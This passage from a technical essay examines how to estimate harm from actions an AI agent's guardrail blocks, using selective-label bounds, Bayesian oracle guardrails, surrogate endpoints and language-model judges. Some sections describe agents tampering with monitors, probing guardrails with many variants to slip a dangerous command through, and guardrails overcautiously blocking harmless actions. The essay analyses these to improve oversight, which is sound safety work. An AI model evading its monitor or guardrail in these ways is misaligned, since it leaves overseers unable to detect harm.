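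Mansouri then examined 390,644 loan applications from 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. Repayment was known for only 53,367 of them. Of three models, one trained to give extra weight to defaults had the lowest tail loss on those loans, at 0.661. When Mansouri extended the estimates to all applicants, with Γ = 1, that model had the highest tail loss, at 0.813.

The second figure relies on extrapolation. LendingClub required a credit score of at least 660, so none of the 180,903 applicants recorded below that score received a loan. Their "seen" rate was a prediction from a model fitted to other people, and Γ measured the distance from that prediction. A guardrail with a fixed threshold leaves the same kind of gap, because no outcomes are observed for the actions it blocks.

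### Choosing which hidden outcomes to recover

Some hidden outcomes already exist and are merely missing from the records. A hospital may not know what happened to a patient who later went elsewhere for treatment, but it could find out by linking its records to another hospital's. Mansouri asks which of these outcomes to recover first when each costs money. For a given model and a fixed loss threshold, the value of recovering one is proportional to

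(range of harm probabilities that Γ allows) × (difference in excess loss between the two outcomes) / (cost of recovery),

where the excess loss is the part of the loss above the threshold. Mansouri proves that recovering outcomes in descending order of this value reaches any target level of ambiguity at the lowest cost.

The rule can favour cases that an analyst might not pick by instinct. If a model gives a 50% chance of harm, its squared error is 0.25 whatever happens, so the analyst learns nothing about the model's tail loss by recovering the outcome. At a prediction of 5%, the error is either 0.0025 or 0.9025, so recovering the outcome is much more informative if it is still uncertain enough under Γ.

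Mansouri tested the rule on the 53,367 loans with known repayment by hiding about 55% of the outcomes, with defaults more likely to be hidden. The true limit was Γ = 3, and Mansouri repeated the experiment with 20 random selections. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in the recommended order removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity at the fixed threshold. Random recovery removed 16%, starting with the cases least likely to have a visible outcome removed 9%, and starting with those where the model was least certain removed essentially none.

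When Mansouri retrained the model after each batch of recovered labels, the targeted rule again left a narrower range than random recovery, with a median width of 0.035 against 0.067. The retrained models had slightly lower tail losses but slightly higher average losses. However, a precisely known tail loss does not make a model useful. A model that always predicts 50% cannot distinguish a safe loan from a risky one, yet its tail loss is exactly 0.25 whatever the missing labels are, while the retrained models' tail losses were about 0.85.

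The experiment supports the rule for outcomes that someone can look up. If staff had never checked some executed actions for harm, the company could use the rule to decide which of them to investigate. But it cannot look up the outcome of a blocked action. Mansouri makes the same distinction for rejected loan applicants, since estimating whether they would have repaid requires an experiment or a causal model.

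### Acting on a wide range

Statisticians have long complained that worst-case bounds are too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, William Cochran considered them for surveys with missing answers in 1953 but abandoned them because the results were often very conservative. When two actions are compared on a yes-or-no harm, the worst-case range for the average effect is always 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero. *What's the Harm?* (2022) bounds a different quantity, the fraction of people a treatment makes worse off.

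Manski replies in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that a precise answer is little help if nobody has reason to believe its assumptions. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. Analysts cannot tell from the log whether Γ is 10 or 1,000, but reporting the bound for each at least shows how much of the answer comes from the assumption.

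For the masked loans, comparing three models in pairs across the 20 selections gave 60 comparisons at each of two tail levels, 90% and 95%. Assuming Γ = 1, Mansouri's method ranked all 120 pairs and got 16 wrong. At the true limit of 3, it made no errors but ranked only 37 pairs, all at the 95% level. The bounds avoided errors by leaving more than two-thirds of the comparisons undecided, and the analyst had to know the right limit.

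A wide range can still settle a decision if one option is better throughout it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* gives a test for replacing an existing algorithm without assumptions about how the labels went missing. The test fills in every missing label as if the existing algorithm's decision had been correct. If a new algorithm is still more accurate for each of two groups of people, and treats them no more unequally, it is better whatever the missing labels are. When such an algorithm exists, the paper shows how to construct one.

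The formal result requires some observed labels of both kinds for every type of case, but a simple count shows how the reasoning could apply to the company. Suppose a new guardrail would have stopped 11 of the 12 harmful actions, wrongly blocked two harmless ones and released five of the 300 blocked actions. In the worst case, all five released actions are harmful, and the new guardrail makes eight errors where the old one made 12. Both guardrails block the other 295 actions, so they make the same errors on those. The new guardrail therefore makes fewer errors in total, whatever the 300 blocked actions would have done.

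The comparison counts every error equally, so it would not justify releasing an action that might destroy the customer records. For catastrophes, the company would have to compare worst cases directly, and the worst-case probability of harm for any action the guardrail always blocks is 100%. A guardrail that acted on that figure would keep blocking these actions indefinitely.

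## The view that a Bayesian model of the world can replace the labels

The worst-case figure of 100% leaves out what people know about how computers work. An engineer who knows that a folder holds only temporary files can predict that deleting it will do no harm, even if nobody has ever deleted it. Such knowledge amounts to a theory of what actions do, and people can use it to predict the effects of untaken actions as well as executed ones. Any one theory may be wrong, so some researchers propose weighting many theories by how well each explains the data, then calculating an action's risk from all of them. The prior then covers whole theories of how the world works, rather than a single rate of catastrophe as in conservative Bayesian inference.

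The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several overlapping groups of co-authors have developed this view in a series of papers. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. One use would be as a guardrail for AI agents. They argue that standard training makes models overconfident, because a model that puts all its belief in one explanation scores as well as one that spreads it over several equally good ones. Suppose two explanations fit the data equally well, and an action has a 40% chance of harm under the first and almost none under the second. A model that happens to settle on the second will approve the action. Averaging the two gives about a 20% chance of harm, which is enough to block it.

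### From theories to a bound on harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a guarantee that does not depend on trying dangerous actions. They consider a set of theories that fit the data equally well, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. The highest probability of harm under any of these theories can't be lower than the probability under the correct one, so it is a safe figure to act on. A majority vote among the theories can fail because the correct one may be in the minority.

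Real theories are not equally plausible, so the full method weights them:

1. List the possible theories and give each one a prior weight, P(τ). Each theory τ assigns probabilities to observations and to harm from any given action.
2. Update the weights on the data D. The new weight, called the posterior, is proportional to the prior weight times the probability of the data under the theory: P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P_τ(D).
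3. Sort the theories from most to least plausible. Keep a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. The theories that remain form the credible set.
4. For a proposed action, find the highest harm probability that any theory in the credible set gives. Block the action if that figure exceeds a threshold.

For example, suppose there are four theories and α is 3%:

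| Theory | Posterior weight | Combined weight so far | Harm probability for the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 25% | 95% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 4% | 99% | 20% |
| 4 | 1% | 100% | 90% |

Theory 4 drops out because its weight of 1% is less than 3% of 100%. Theory 3 stays in, so the bound is 20%. The weighted average over all four theories is only 1.9%.

Write τ* for the true theory and δ for an acceptable chance of failure. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

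α < δ × P(τ*),

then with probability at least 1−δ the credible set contains the true theory at every moment, however long the system runs. The bound is then at least as high as the true probability of harm for every action that anyone might propose.

The proof works because data from the true theory rarely count heavily against it. Each observation z multiplies a rival theory's odds against the true one by P_rival(z) / P_τ*(z). Since z occurs with probability P_τ*(z), the average of this factor is

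Σ P_τ*(z) × P_rival(z) / P_τ*(z) = Σ P_rival(z) ≤ 1,

where the sums run over the observations that can occur. Rivals therefore do not gain on average, and a result called Ville's inequality limits how far luck can carry them. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a share whose price does not rise on average. The chance that such a share ever reaches 20 times its purchase price is at most one in 20. Likewise, there is at most a 5% chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below a twentieth of its prior weight.

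This guarantee is stronger than conformal prediction's in that it holds for all actions at once instead of on average, and it requires no outcomes for the action in question. But it assumes that the true theory is on the list with a positive prior weight, and choosing α requires some idea of how large that weight is. In the example, an α of 3% gives 95% confidence only if the true theory's prior weight was above 60%. If that weight was 1%, the same confidence requires an α below 0.05%. Theory 4 then enters the credible set, and the bound rises from 20% to 90%.

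A simpler rule applies to independent observations from a fixed process. It selects the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability as the bound. With enough data, the true theory has the largest posterior weight. If another theory has the largest product, its harm probability must be higher than the true theory's, so the bound holds. The proof does not give the amount of data required.

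### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. There are ten arms, and each has some of ten possible features, which the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of one. The agent starts by treating all 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lists as equally likely. Each list is a theory about the rewards of every arm, so a reward from one arm is also evidence about the others.

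If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the game ends. The limit is the average reward expected from the best arm, so seeking high rewards makes an explosion more likely. Games last for up to 25 pulls. Four guardrails each block any arm whose estimated probability of causing an explosion exceeds a threshold. The first uses the hidden list and serves as a benchmark, the second averages over the posterior, the third uses the credible set, and the fourth uses the simpler rule, whose assumptions do not hold in this game.

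Over 10,000 games, the benchmark almost eliminated explosions at low thresholds. At a threshold of 10% it often failed, because a 10% risk on every pull compounds to a 93% risk over 25 pulls. The averaging guardrail also prevented explosions at low thresholds, but at higher ones it allowed many and generally earned less than the benchmark.

The credible-set guardrail blocked almost everything when α was near zero, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near one, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like averaging, though sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The simpler rule was about as cautious as the credible set with a low α.

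For 95% confidence in this game, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above 1/1,024. The guarantee therefore probably did not cover the settings that let the agent earn much. In another test, an agent chose arms at random with no guardrail. The credible-set estimate was at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem guaranteed. At large values of α, however, it usually underestimated the risk of arms with a true explosion probability of 50%, and the good overall result came from safer arms.

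The experiment does show that a guardrail can estimate the risk of a harm without any examples of it. Every game started afresh, so the agent never saw an explosion before the one that ended the game. This was possible because the designers supplied a complete list of theories and an exact rule connecting rewards to explosions, which made every safe pull informative about the dangerous ones. The company has no such list, and most of its agent's harmless actions reveal little about the blocked ones.

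### Two theories that no log can separate

Suppose one of the company's 300 blocked commands would delete a folder. Under theory A, the folder contains only temporary files, and the command has a 0.1% chance of doing harm. Under theory B, the folder also contains a link to the customer database, and the chance is 40%. The two theories give identical predictions for every action that the agent has executed. Each new observation then multiplies both weights by the same number, so

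P(A | D) / P(B | D) = P(A) / P(B).

If A starts at 90% and B at 10%, the ratio is still nine to one after 9,700 executed actions, or after ten million.

To have 95% confidence in the bound if B is true, the company needs an α below 0.05 × 10%, or 0.5%. B's weight of 10% is far above that, so B never leaves the credible set, the bound stays at 40%, and a guardrail with a 1% threshold blocks the command forever. That may be the right decision, but it depends on B's prior weight and not on anything in the log.

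Averaging gives 4.09%, which also exceeds the threshold. But if B had started with a probability of 1%, the average would have been 0.5% and the guardrail would have allowed the command. Neither average is calibrated in the usual sense, because if the company executed many such commands, either 0.1% or 40% of them would do harm, depending on which theory was true.

The simpler rule can fail here. If B starts with a weight of 0.1%, its weight times its harm probability is 0.04%, while A's is 0.0999%. The rule picks A and gives a harm probability of 0.1%, even if B is true and the real figure is 40%. Bengio and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring all theories to differ in their predictions about observations. Their two propositions for independent data, that the posterior converges on the true theory and that the simpler rule's bound eventually holds, both depend on this condition. The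 credible-set propositions hold without it, because the set keeps both theories when observations cannot distinguish them.

A footnote in the same paper also reintroduces the positivity requirement. If a theory is a probability distribution over what the system observes, including its own actions, what follows an action can be calculated only if that action has a probability above zero. For a command that the guardrail always blocks, the prediction has to come from assumptions that connect the command to other actions.

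Such connections often exist, and the Bayesian view improves most on reweighting when they do. The company could list the folder's contents without deleting anything. If the link to the database appears, A is wrong, and if a reliable listing shows no link, B is wrong. Bengio and colleagues (2025) suggest that Scientist AI could propose experiments in proportion to how much they would reduce uncertainty about the theories. A guardrail would screen out the dangerous experiments, and people would carry out the rest. With weights of 90% and 10% on the two theories, listing the folder would provide up to 0.47 bits of information on average, while executing more commands on which A and B agree would provide none. There may be no comparable test when the harm depends on people outside the company.

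### Harm and the record of harm

A theory that predicts the state of the world after an action still has to connect that state to harm. Bengio and colleagues require some process that produces information about harm, though developers need not write down a safety rule, and they leave the construction of that process to future work. The system may observe harm, or a fixed rule may identify it from the predicted state, for example by counting any state in which the customer records are missing as harmful. They also allow for harm that never appears in the data. A language model might then supply the rule, "perhaps unreliably", so another model's judgement would replace the label.

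A record of harm can also be wrong. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory of when harm occurs with a theory of when harm is recorded. As long as the recording works, the two make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. But an agent might destroy a file while a broken monitor records no harm. If the theory of true harm gave that record a 1% chance and the theory of recorded harm gave it 99%, the odds shift by a factor of 99 towards recorded harm, and away from the theory the guardrail needs to detect such failures.

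They reply that the guardrail can act before the recording first fails. With a small enough α, the credible set very probably contains both theories while the recording works. If the theory of true harm also counts tampering with the monitor as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. The protection ends once an attempt succeeds, because the data then come from the recording process and no longer reflect true harm.

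### LawZero's safety argument

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer safety argument for Scientist AI, which the Montreal research organisation LawZero is developing. Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, is a neural network that takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Developers train it on a fixed dataset that separates facts, such as measurements, from records of what people have said. If someone writes on a web page that a command is safe, the dataset records that they wrote this, and the Predictor has to estimate how likely it is to be true.

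The guardrail uses the same Predictor to compare the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system gives no answer.

The argument's guarantees are relative to the posterior that follows from the prior and the dataset. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its only target is this posterior, and they accept that the posterior can be mistaken. More computation brings the Predictor closer to the posterior but does not correct errors in the posterior itself. With the weights of 90% and 10% above, a perfect Predictor would give the folder command a 4.09% chance of doing harm. This estimate would count as accurate even though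 the true figure is either 0.1% or 40%.

This guardrail averages over theories instead of using the most cautious one. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), on agents that learn from a fixed log, notes that averaging over plausible models is never more pessimistic than assuming the worst of them. Averaging reduces needless blocking, but decisions about blocked actions then depend more on the exact prior weights.

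The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. It groups all possible Predictors by their training loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the posterior's. The chance is then at most

C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training multiplies that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a chatbot harms 100 users through 100 conversational turns each, and the guardrail has to misjudge every turn. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, and nobody has measured R or C for a real system.

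This reasoning does not extend to the company's problem. One wrong prediction about one command could destroy the customer records, but the paper excludes harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computation. It also uses the posterior to measure danger, so a hazard counts for little if the posterior assigns it little probability. The paper states that its theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

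A further assumption is that many small risks do not add up to a large one. If each of 10,000 releases added 0.001 to the natural logarithm of the odds of a catastrophe, and these effects accumulated, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold, and a risk of one in a million would become about 2%. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume that the total risk stays acceptable for each use.

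### Training that ignores the consequences of deployment

A predictor that influences events can be accurate because it causes what it predicts. LawZero's example is a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly on purpose. To remove any incentive to do this, Bengio and colleagues require training to be consequence-invariant, which means developers may not reward, rank or select a Predictor because of what happens, or what they expect or want to happen, when people use its answers. The formal definition uses swaps of future outcomes that leave the past and the prior unchanged, such as exchanging heads and tails in a future coin toss. Training must treat a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike, a test that the posterior itself passes.

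Learning from deployment also calls for caution because only executed actions have outcomes, so a guardrail could improve its measured accuracy by blocking the actions that are hardest to predict. If developers selected guardrails by that measure, they might favour ones whose errors go unmeasured.

The requirement also restricts how developers can use ordinary calibration checks. They can measure calibration on the fixed dataset, but they cannot choose between two versions of the Predictor by comparing the errors each makes after deployment. Developers can use deployment outcomes only by adding them to a later, larger dataset for a new round of training. The company may still calculate how often actions rated at 1% did harm. If 5% of them did, it could add the records to the next dataset, but it could not use the discrepancy to adjust or select the current Predictor.

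Bengio and colleagues assume that the data become more informative about the world over time, but only about what observable events can reveal. Under their definitions, the outcome of an action that the guardrail always blocks counts as observable only if somebody could deduce it from other facts. Another round of training may therefore still not distinguish theory A from theory B.

Untaken actions also appear within training. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe asking the Predictor how likely an event would be if the Predictor gave one answer or another. They write that evaluating these potential outcomes accurately remains an open problem. The system, which is still in development, would not run its own experiments to find out.

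### Misspecification, overcaution and approximation error

All of these bounds can fail if the true theory is missing from the list, a problem statisticians call misspecification. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories, one that favours heads and one that favours tails by the same amount. Suppose the theories put the chance of heads at 90% and 10%. Whenever there have been three more tails than heads, the second theory is 729 times as plausible as the first. If heads stands for harm and α is 1%, the first theory then drops out of the credible set and the bound is 10%, although the true risk is 50%. With more tosses, the weights keep swinging from one theory to the other.

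They reply that for independent data the posterior still concentrates on whichever theories are closest to the truth. But in the coin example, both theories are equally close and neither gives the right risk. A theory can also fit the executed actions well but be badly wrong about the blocked ones. The 2026 paper gives a more ambitious reply. It allows theories of any length in ordinary language, mathematics and computer code, which should include every known scientific model.

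A list that broad is more likely to give the truth a positive prior weight, but that weight may be tiny. Each extra bit needed to write down a theory halves its prior, so a theory 30 bits longer than another starts with about a billionth of its weight. A credible set would need an extremely small α to include such a theory, and it would then also include a great many alarming theories.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as their first open problem. Simple theories may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding a mentor, which Cohen and Hutter (2020) had proposed in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Cohen and Hutter's agent collects its most plausible theories until they make up a fixed share of the posterior, then follows the plan with the best worst case among them. It hands the decision to a mentor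 when the mentor's expected result is sufficiently better than that worst case, or when the worst case has no value. A mentor who judged B false could end the deadlock over the folder by running the command.

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over so many theories, so a neural network has to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues propose estimating the network's error and lowering the blocking threshold to compensate. If the estimate for an action is 0.8% but could be off by half a percentage point, a guardrail with a limit of 1% should block it. They suggest methods such as conformal prediction for estimating the error. Here the network's estimates would be checked against more careful calculations of the posterior, so the margin would cover errors of computation but not errors in the posterior itself.

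An agent may also search for the network's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly passes one dangerous command in 1,000, and the errors are independent, an agent that tries 1,000 variants has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The 2024 paper lists this problem as unsolved. The 2025 paper suggests spending more computation on suspicious cases and rejecting requests that rest on extremely improbable assumptions.

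The approximation can also miss a theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They would start the system with all the theories that human scientists have proposed, but they accept that it may not find the rest. If a blocked action is catastrophic for a reason nobody has thought of, neither the average across theories nor the most cautious theory in the set will reflect it.

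## The view that related measurements can stand in for harm

When people who test drugs or AI agents can't observe a harm, they usually use a proxy label, which is a measurement or judgement they can get now. It might be a blood-pressure reading in place of a later stroke, a specialist's opinion on whether a patient would have recovered, or a language model's rating of an agent's action. The company could have all 300 blocked actions rated in an afternoon, and then run any method that requires labels. How much the company can learn about harm from the results depends on how often the proxy and the harm differ, and in which cases.

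### Surrogate endpoints

Drug trials often rely on a surrogate endpoint, an early or easily measured result that stands in for the one patients care about. For example, *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* tests whether relapses in the first year of treatment for multiple sclerosis can stand in for worsening disability at two years.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the classic definition of a valid surrogate in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test for an effect of treatment on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the true endpoint. His main condition concerns the rate of events over time. For a yes-or-no harm Y, a surrogate S and an action A, it becomes

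P(Y = 1 | S, A) = P(Y = 1 | S).

A surrogate must predict the harm, and once we know the surrogate, knowing which action somebody took must not improve the prediction. Suppose a company uses the number of alerts from its monitoring software as a surrogate for damage. A command that switches off the monitor produces no alerts, but damage is more likely after that command than after other commands that produce no alerts. The surrogate fails the second requirement because knowing the command improves the prediction of damage.

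Researchers usually check the condition by testing whether the treatment still has a statistically significant effect on the true endpoint after they adjust for the surrogate. A trial can pass this check merely because it is too small to detect the remaining effect. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Meeting the criteria also doesn't establish causation. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that the statistical model behind them ignores common causes of the surrogate and the final outcome.

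One possible result is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment makes outcomes worse even though it improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes. In a well-known case from the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients who had them were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, to 755 patients and a placebo to 743, after first checking that drug treatment suppressed each patient's irregular beats. Over an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 on the placebo.

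The trial could expose the problem because it recorded deaths under both treatments. The company has no such comparison for a blocked command, and it can't count the alerts the command would have set off. Surrogates are therefore most useful for slow or rare harms from actions that were executed. Near misses can serve as surrogates if mild and severe events have the same causes. An untaken action needs a proxy that can be obtained without executing it, usually a judgement.

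### Expert judgements of what would have happened

*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to label unseen outcomes by judgement, and it covers the patients that Shen and colleagues studied. In it, 38 specialists reviewed 1,431 patients who had died after doctors withdrew life support or after a fatal complication. Three or four specialists reviewed each case together, then separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. They used a seven-step scale from no chance to more than 50%.

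For 36% of the patients, every expert put the chance of recovery below 1%, a threshold clinicians had earlier identified as important. For 16%, every expert put it at 1% or more. The experts disagreed about the other 48%, but their estimates were still much more informative than worst-case bounds. Counting every unseen outcome as a possible recovery would have raised the share of good outcomes from 26% to 86%, while the experts' median estimate was below 1%.

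Elmer and colleagues also tested the experts by showing them 34 cases again at least a year later, and their typical answer did not change. In another test, Elmer and colleagues mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome. The median estimate for these patients was the highest step, and no estimate was below the 25–50% step. But a panel that was too optimistic about everyone would also have passed this test. The experts also saw these patients' records up to discharge, which may have made recovery easier to recognise. Elmer and colleagues accept that they can't reliably assess calibration for most of the cases. The experts knew how those patients had died, and had built their expertise in a field where withdrawing treatment hides the outcome.

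Shen and colleagues used these judgements to train and evaluate models. They converted each expert's answer to a probability and averaged these for each patient. They trained neural networks on the 1,068 patients with observed outcomes, adding a penalty when predictions for the other 1,429 differed from the experts' judgements. Each patient's prediction came from a model that had not trained on that patient. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

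| Weight on expert judgements | AUROC, observed patients | Brier score, observed patients | Average gap from experts, unobserved patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The lower two models also gave extra weight to observed poor outcomes. All three models rank the observed patients almost equally well, so an analyst who looked only at AUROC would see little difference between them. But the last model's probabilities are worse than a constant guess of 50%, which would score 0.25. It came close to the experts partly by giving almost everyone a low chance, including patients whom every expert had put at 1% or more.

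The model trained only on observed outcomes gave the other patients much higher chances of recovery than the experts did. The experts may well be closer to the truth, since the two groups of patients differ, but there are no outcomes to confirm this. Shen and colleagues warn that a model that matches the experts' estimates doesn't necessarily give the true probabilities.

### Proxies that depend on past decisions

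A proxy that is accurate in every labelled case can still mislead about unlabelled ones. Schubert and colleagues trained models on examined heart patients, and these models ranked untested patients worse than chance because doctors had chosen whom to examine using information the models lacked. The study used two proxies for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. For the 2,437 emergency visits that led to the examination, the proxy was a stent or bypass. For the 65,854 visits without cardiac testing, it was a later cardiac event. The second proxy is imperfect because some missed disease causes no such event and some events have other causes.

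This selection distorts some models more than others, depending on the diagnosis they learn to predict. Schubert and colleagues divided the untested patients into ten equal groups by predicted risk. The rate of cardiac events rose from 2.7% in the lowest group to 30.5% in the highest when the model was trained to recognise complete artery blockage, but fell from 34.3% to 5.7% when it was trained on unstable angina. A model trained on a broad label that combined several forms of the disease had an AUROC of 0.517, close to chance, because events were common at both ends of its risk scale.

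All of these labels were legitimate diagnoses, so checking them for clerical errors would not have exposed the problem. In a simulation, reweighting with the information available to the model did not prevent the reversal. Reweighting by the true chance of being tested prevented it, but required the information the model lacked. Schubert and colleagues recommend choosing a target that can be inferred from the inputs, then checking the model against untested patients' later outcomes. That check is possible in medicine because untested patients still have later outcomes, whereas a blocked command does not.

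### Language models as judges

Developers of AI agents increasingly use language models to label harm. A judge model reads the record of an agent's actions and rates it as safe or unsafe, which costs far less than a human review. Its agreement with human ratings depends partly on how precise the question is. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), where each case had its own written safety criterion, the judge matched two human annotators on 202 of the 210 records where the annotators agreed with each other. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports at most two disagreements in 40 cases for each model in one experiment. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a judge that scored responses to harmful requests agreed with a human on 86% of 400 outputs. The kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74.

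Judges did worse when the records were varied and the standard of safety was general. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) found in *AgentAuditor* that GPT-4.1 matched human labels on 77% of such records, or 87% when it was given worked examples of similar cases. On two other sets of records, individual human annotators scored 94% and 96%, and the best judge with worked examples did about as well. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as unsafe. Luo and colleagues labelled the ambiguous records by both a strict and a lenient standard, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 83% of the strict labels but only 74% of the lenient ones.

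*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,000 synthetic records, about half of them unsafe. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, classified 73.7% of them correctly. It caught 87% of the unsafe records, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Newer models may do better.

Judges recognise some kinds of harm less reliably than others. When Li and colleagues asked four models to name the main harm in each unsafe record, at least some often identified losses of privacy, money or security. None was right more than 16% of the time for psychological harm, or as much as 30% of the time for lost function or opportunity. The models were even worse at naming how the agent had failed, but the categories of failure are vague, and human annotators agreed on them only 67% of the time.

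A judge can also agree with people on most records and still miss many harms. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) reproduces the results of OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark of agents that operate a computer. OS-Harm's GPT-4.1 judge agreed with people on 84% of 150 records and raised only two false alarms, but it missed 22 of the 61 unsafe records. In 15 of the 22 missed records, the user had deliberately asked for something harmful.

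Setia and colleagues suspected that evidence of harm is often missing from the record. They compared a judge that read the record with one that could only inspect the files, accounts and settings the agent left behind. In two test environments, the record-reading judge caught 53% of confirmed harms. Flagging a case when either judge reported harm raised that to 94%. On the OS-Harm records the gain was smaller, from 67% to 77%, and false alarms rose from 6 to 15 of 86 harmless cases.

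The record-reading judge tended to miss harms that looked like routine work, such as a sensitive file copied to an unusual place. In 27 of its 31 misses in the two environments, its stated reasons included that the action was authorised, requested or routine. In a small experiment, Setia and colleagues added a statement of authorisation to the task without changing the agent's command or its effects. The record-reading judge caught the harm in four of six runs without the statement and one of six with it, but there were too few runs to rule out chance. The inspecting judge caught all six in both conditions, but it missed harms that left no lasting change and could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed.

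The company can't use the inspecting judge on its 300 blocked actions, because those actions made no changes to inspect. A judge of these actions can read only the proposal and its context, which is less than the record-reading judge had.

### The α + ε bound

Suppose an analyst calibrates conformal prediction sets on proxy labels instead of harm labels. Write C for the prediction set, Y for the true outcome and Ỹ for the proxy. If the set contains the proxy, and the proxy equals the true outcome, then the set contains the true outcome. A set can therefore miss the true outcome only if it misses the proxy or if the two differ:

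P(Y ∉ C) ≤ P(Ỹ ∉ C) + P(Ỹ ≠ Y) ≤ α + ε,

where α is the error rate for the proxy and ε is the highest probability that proxy and outcome differ. If α is 5% and ε is 4%, the sets miss the true outcome at most 9% of the time. To keep the total below 10% with the same proxy, the analyst has to calibrate at 6%.

In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) give a closely related correction, though their formula adds the noise term to α when it should subtract it. They consider the correction unnecessary in most realistic cases, because random label errors make a model look worse than it is, which makes the prediction sets larger. In one test, they calibrated on labels from a single annotator per image, which differed from the majority label of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of images. Coverage of the majority label rose from 90% to about 93%.

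Coverage fell below its target in a simulation in which annotators mislabelled the rarest class as the most common one. Einbinder and colleagues note that medical labels can have this kind of error when abnormal cases are rare. Harm judges can also make it. The OS-Harm judge called 22 unsafe records safe and two safe records unsafe. When a model gives a harmful action a low probability of harm, the true label produces a large conformal score. If the judge calls the action harmless, that score is missing from the calibration data and the cut-off may be too low. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) confirms that label errors can raise or lower coverage. According to *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026), coverage carries over to the true labels if scores based on them fall below the cut-off at least as often as scores based on the noisy labels.

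For rare harms, the bound is too weak to be useful. Suppose one action in 10,000 does harm and the judge is wrong 1% of the time. The share of harmful actions whose sets omit harm is at most

(α + ε) / P(Y = 1).

With ε at 1%, this bound is at least 0.01/0.0001, or 100. A share can't exceed 1, so the bound permits the sets to miss every harmful action.

The judge's ratings can't establish the rate of such harms either. Among a million actions, the judge would flag 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, or 1.0098% of the total. If no action were harmful, it would flag 1%. To detect that difference, the company would have to know the false-alarm rate to within about 0.01 percentage points, which would require auditing nearly four million harmless actions.

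A more accurate judge would help only if its error rate were far below the rate of harm. The rate of harm here is 0.01%, so a judge that called every action harmless would be wrong only 0.01% of the time. By the rule of three, showing that a judge's error rate is even that low would take about 30,000 audited cases without an error. The auditors would have to be at least as reliable, but the two annotators in *LPS-Bench* disagreed on six of 216 records, or 2.8%.

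If the company calibrates on ratings of a random sample of blocked actions, positivity is no longer a problem, because any blocked action can be rated. But to measure ε among blocked actions, the company would need the harm labels it set out to replace, since an audit of executed actions gives ε only for executed actions.

### Ranking and screening

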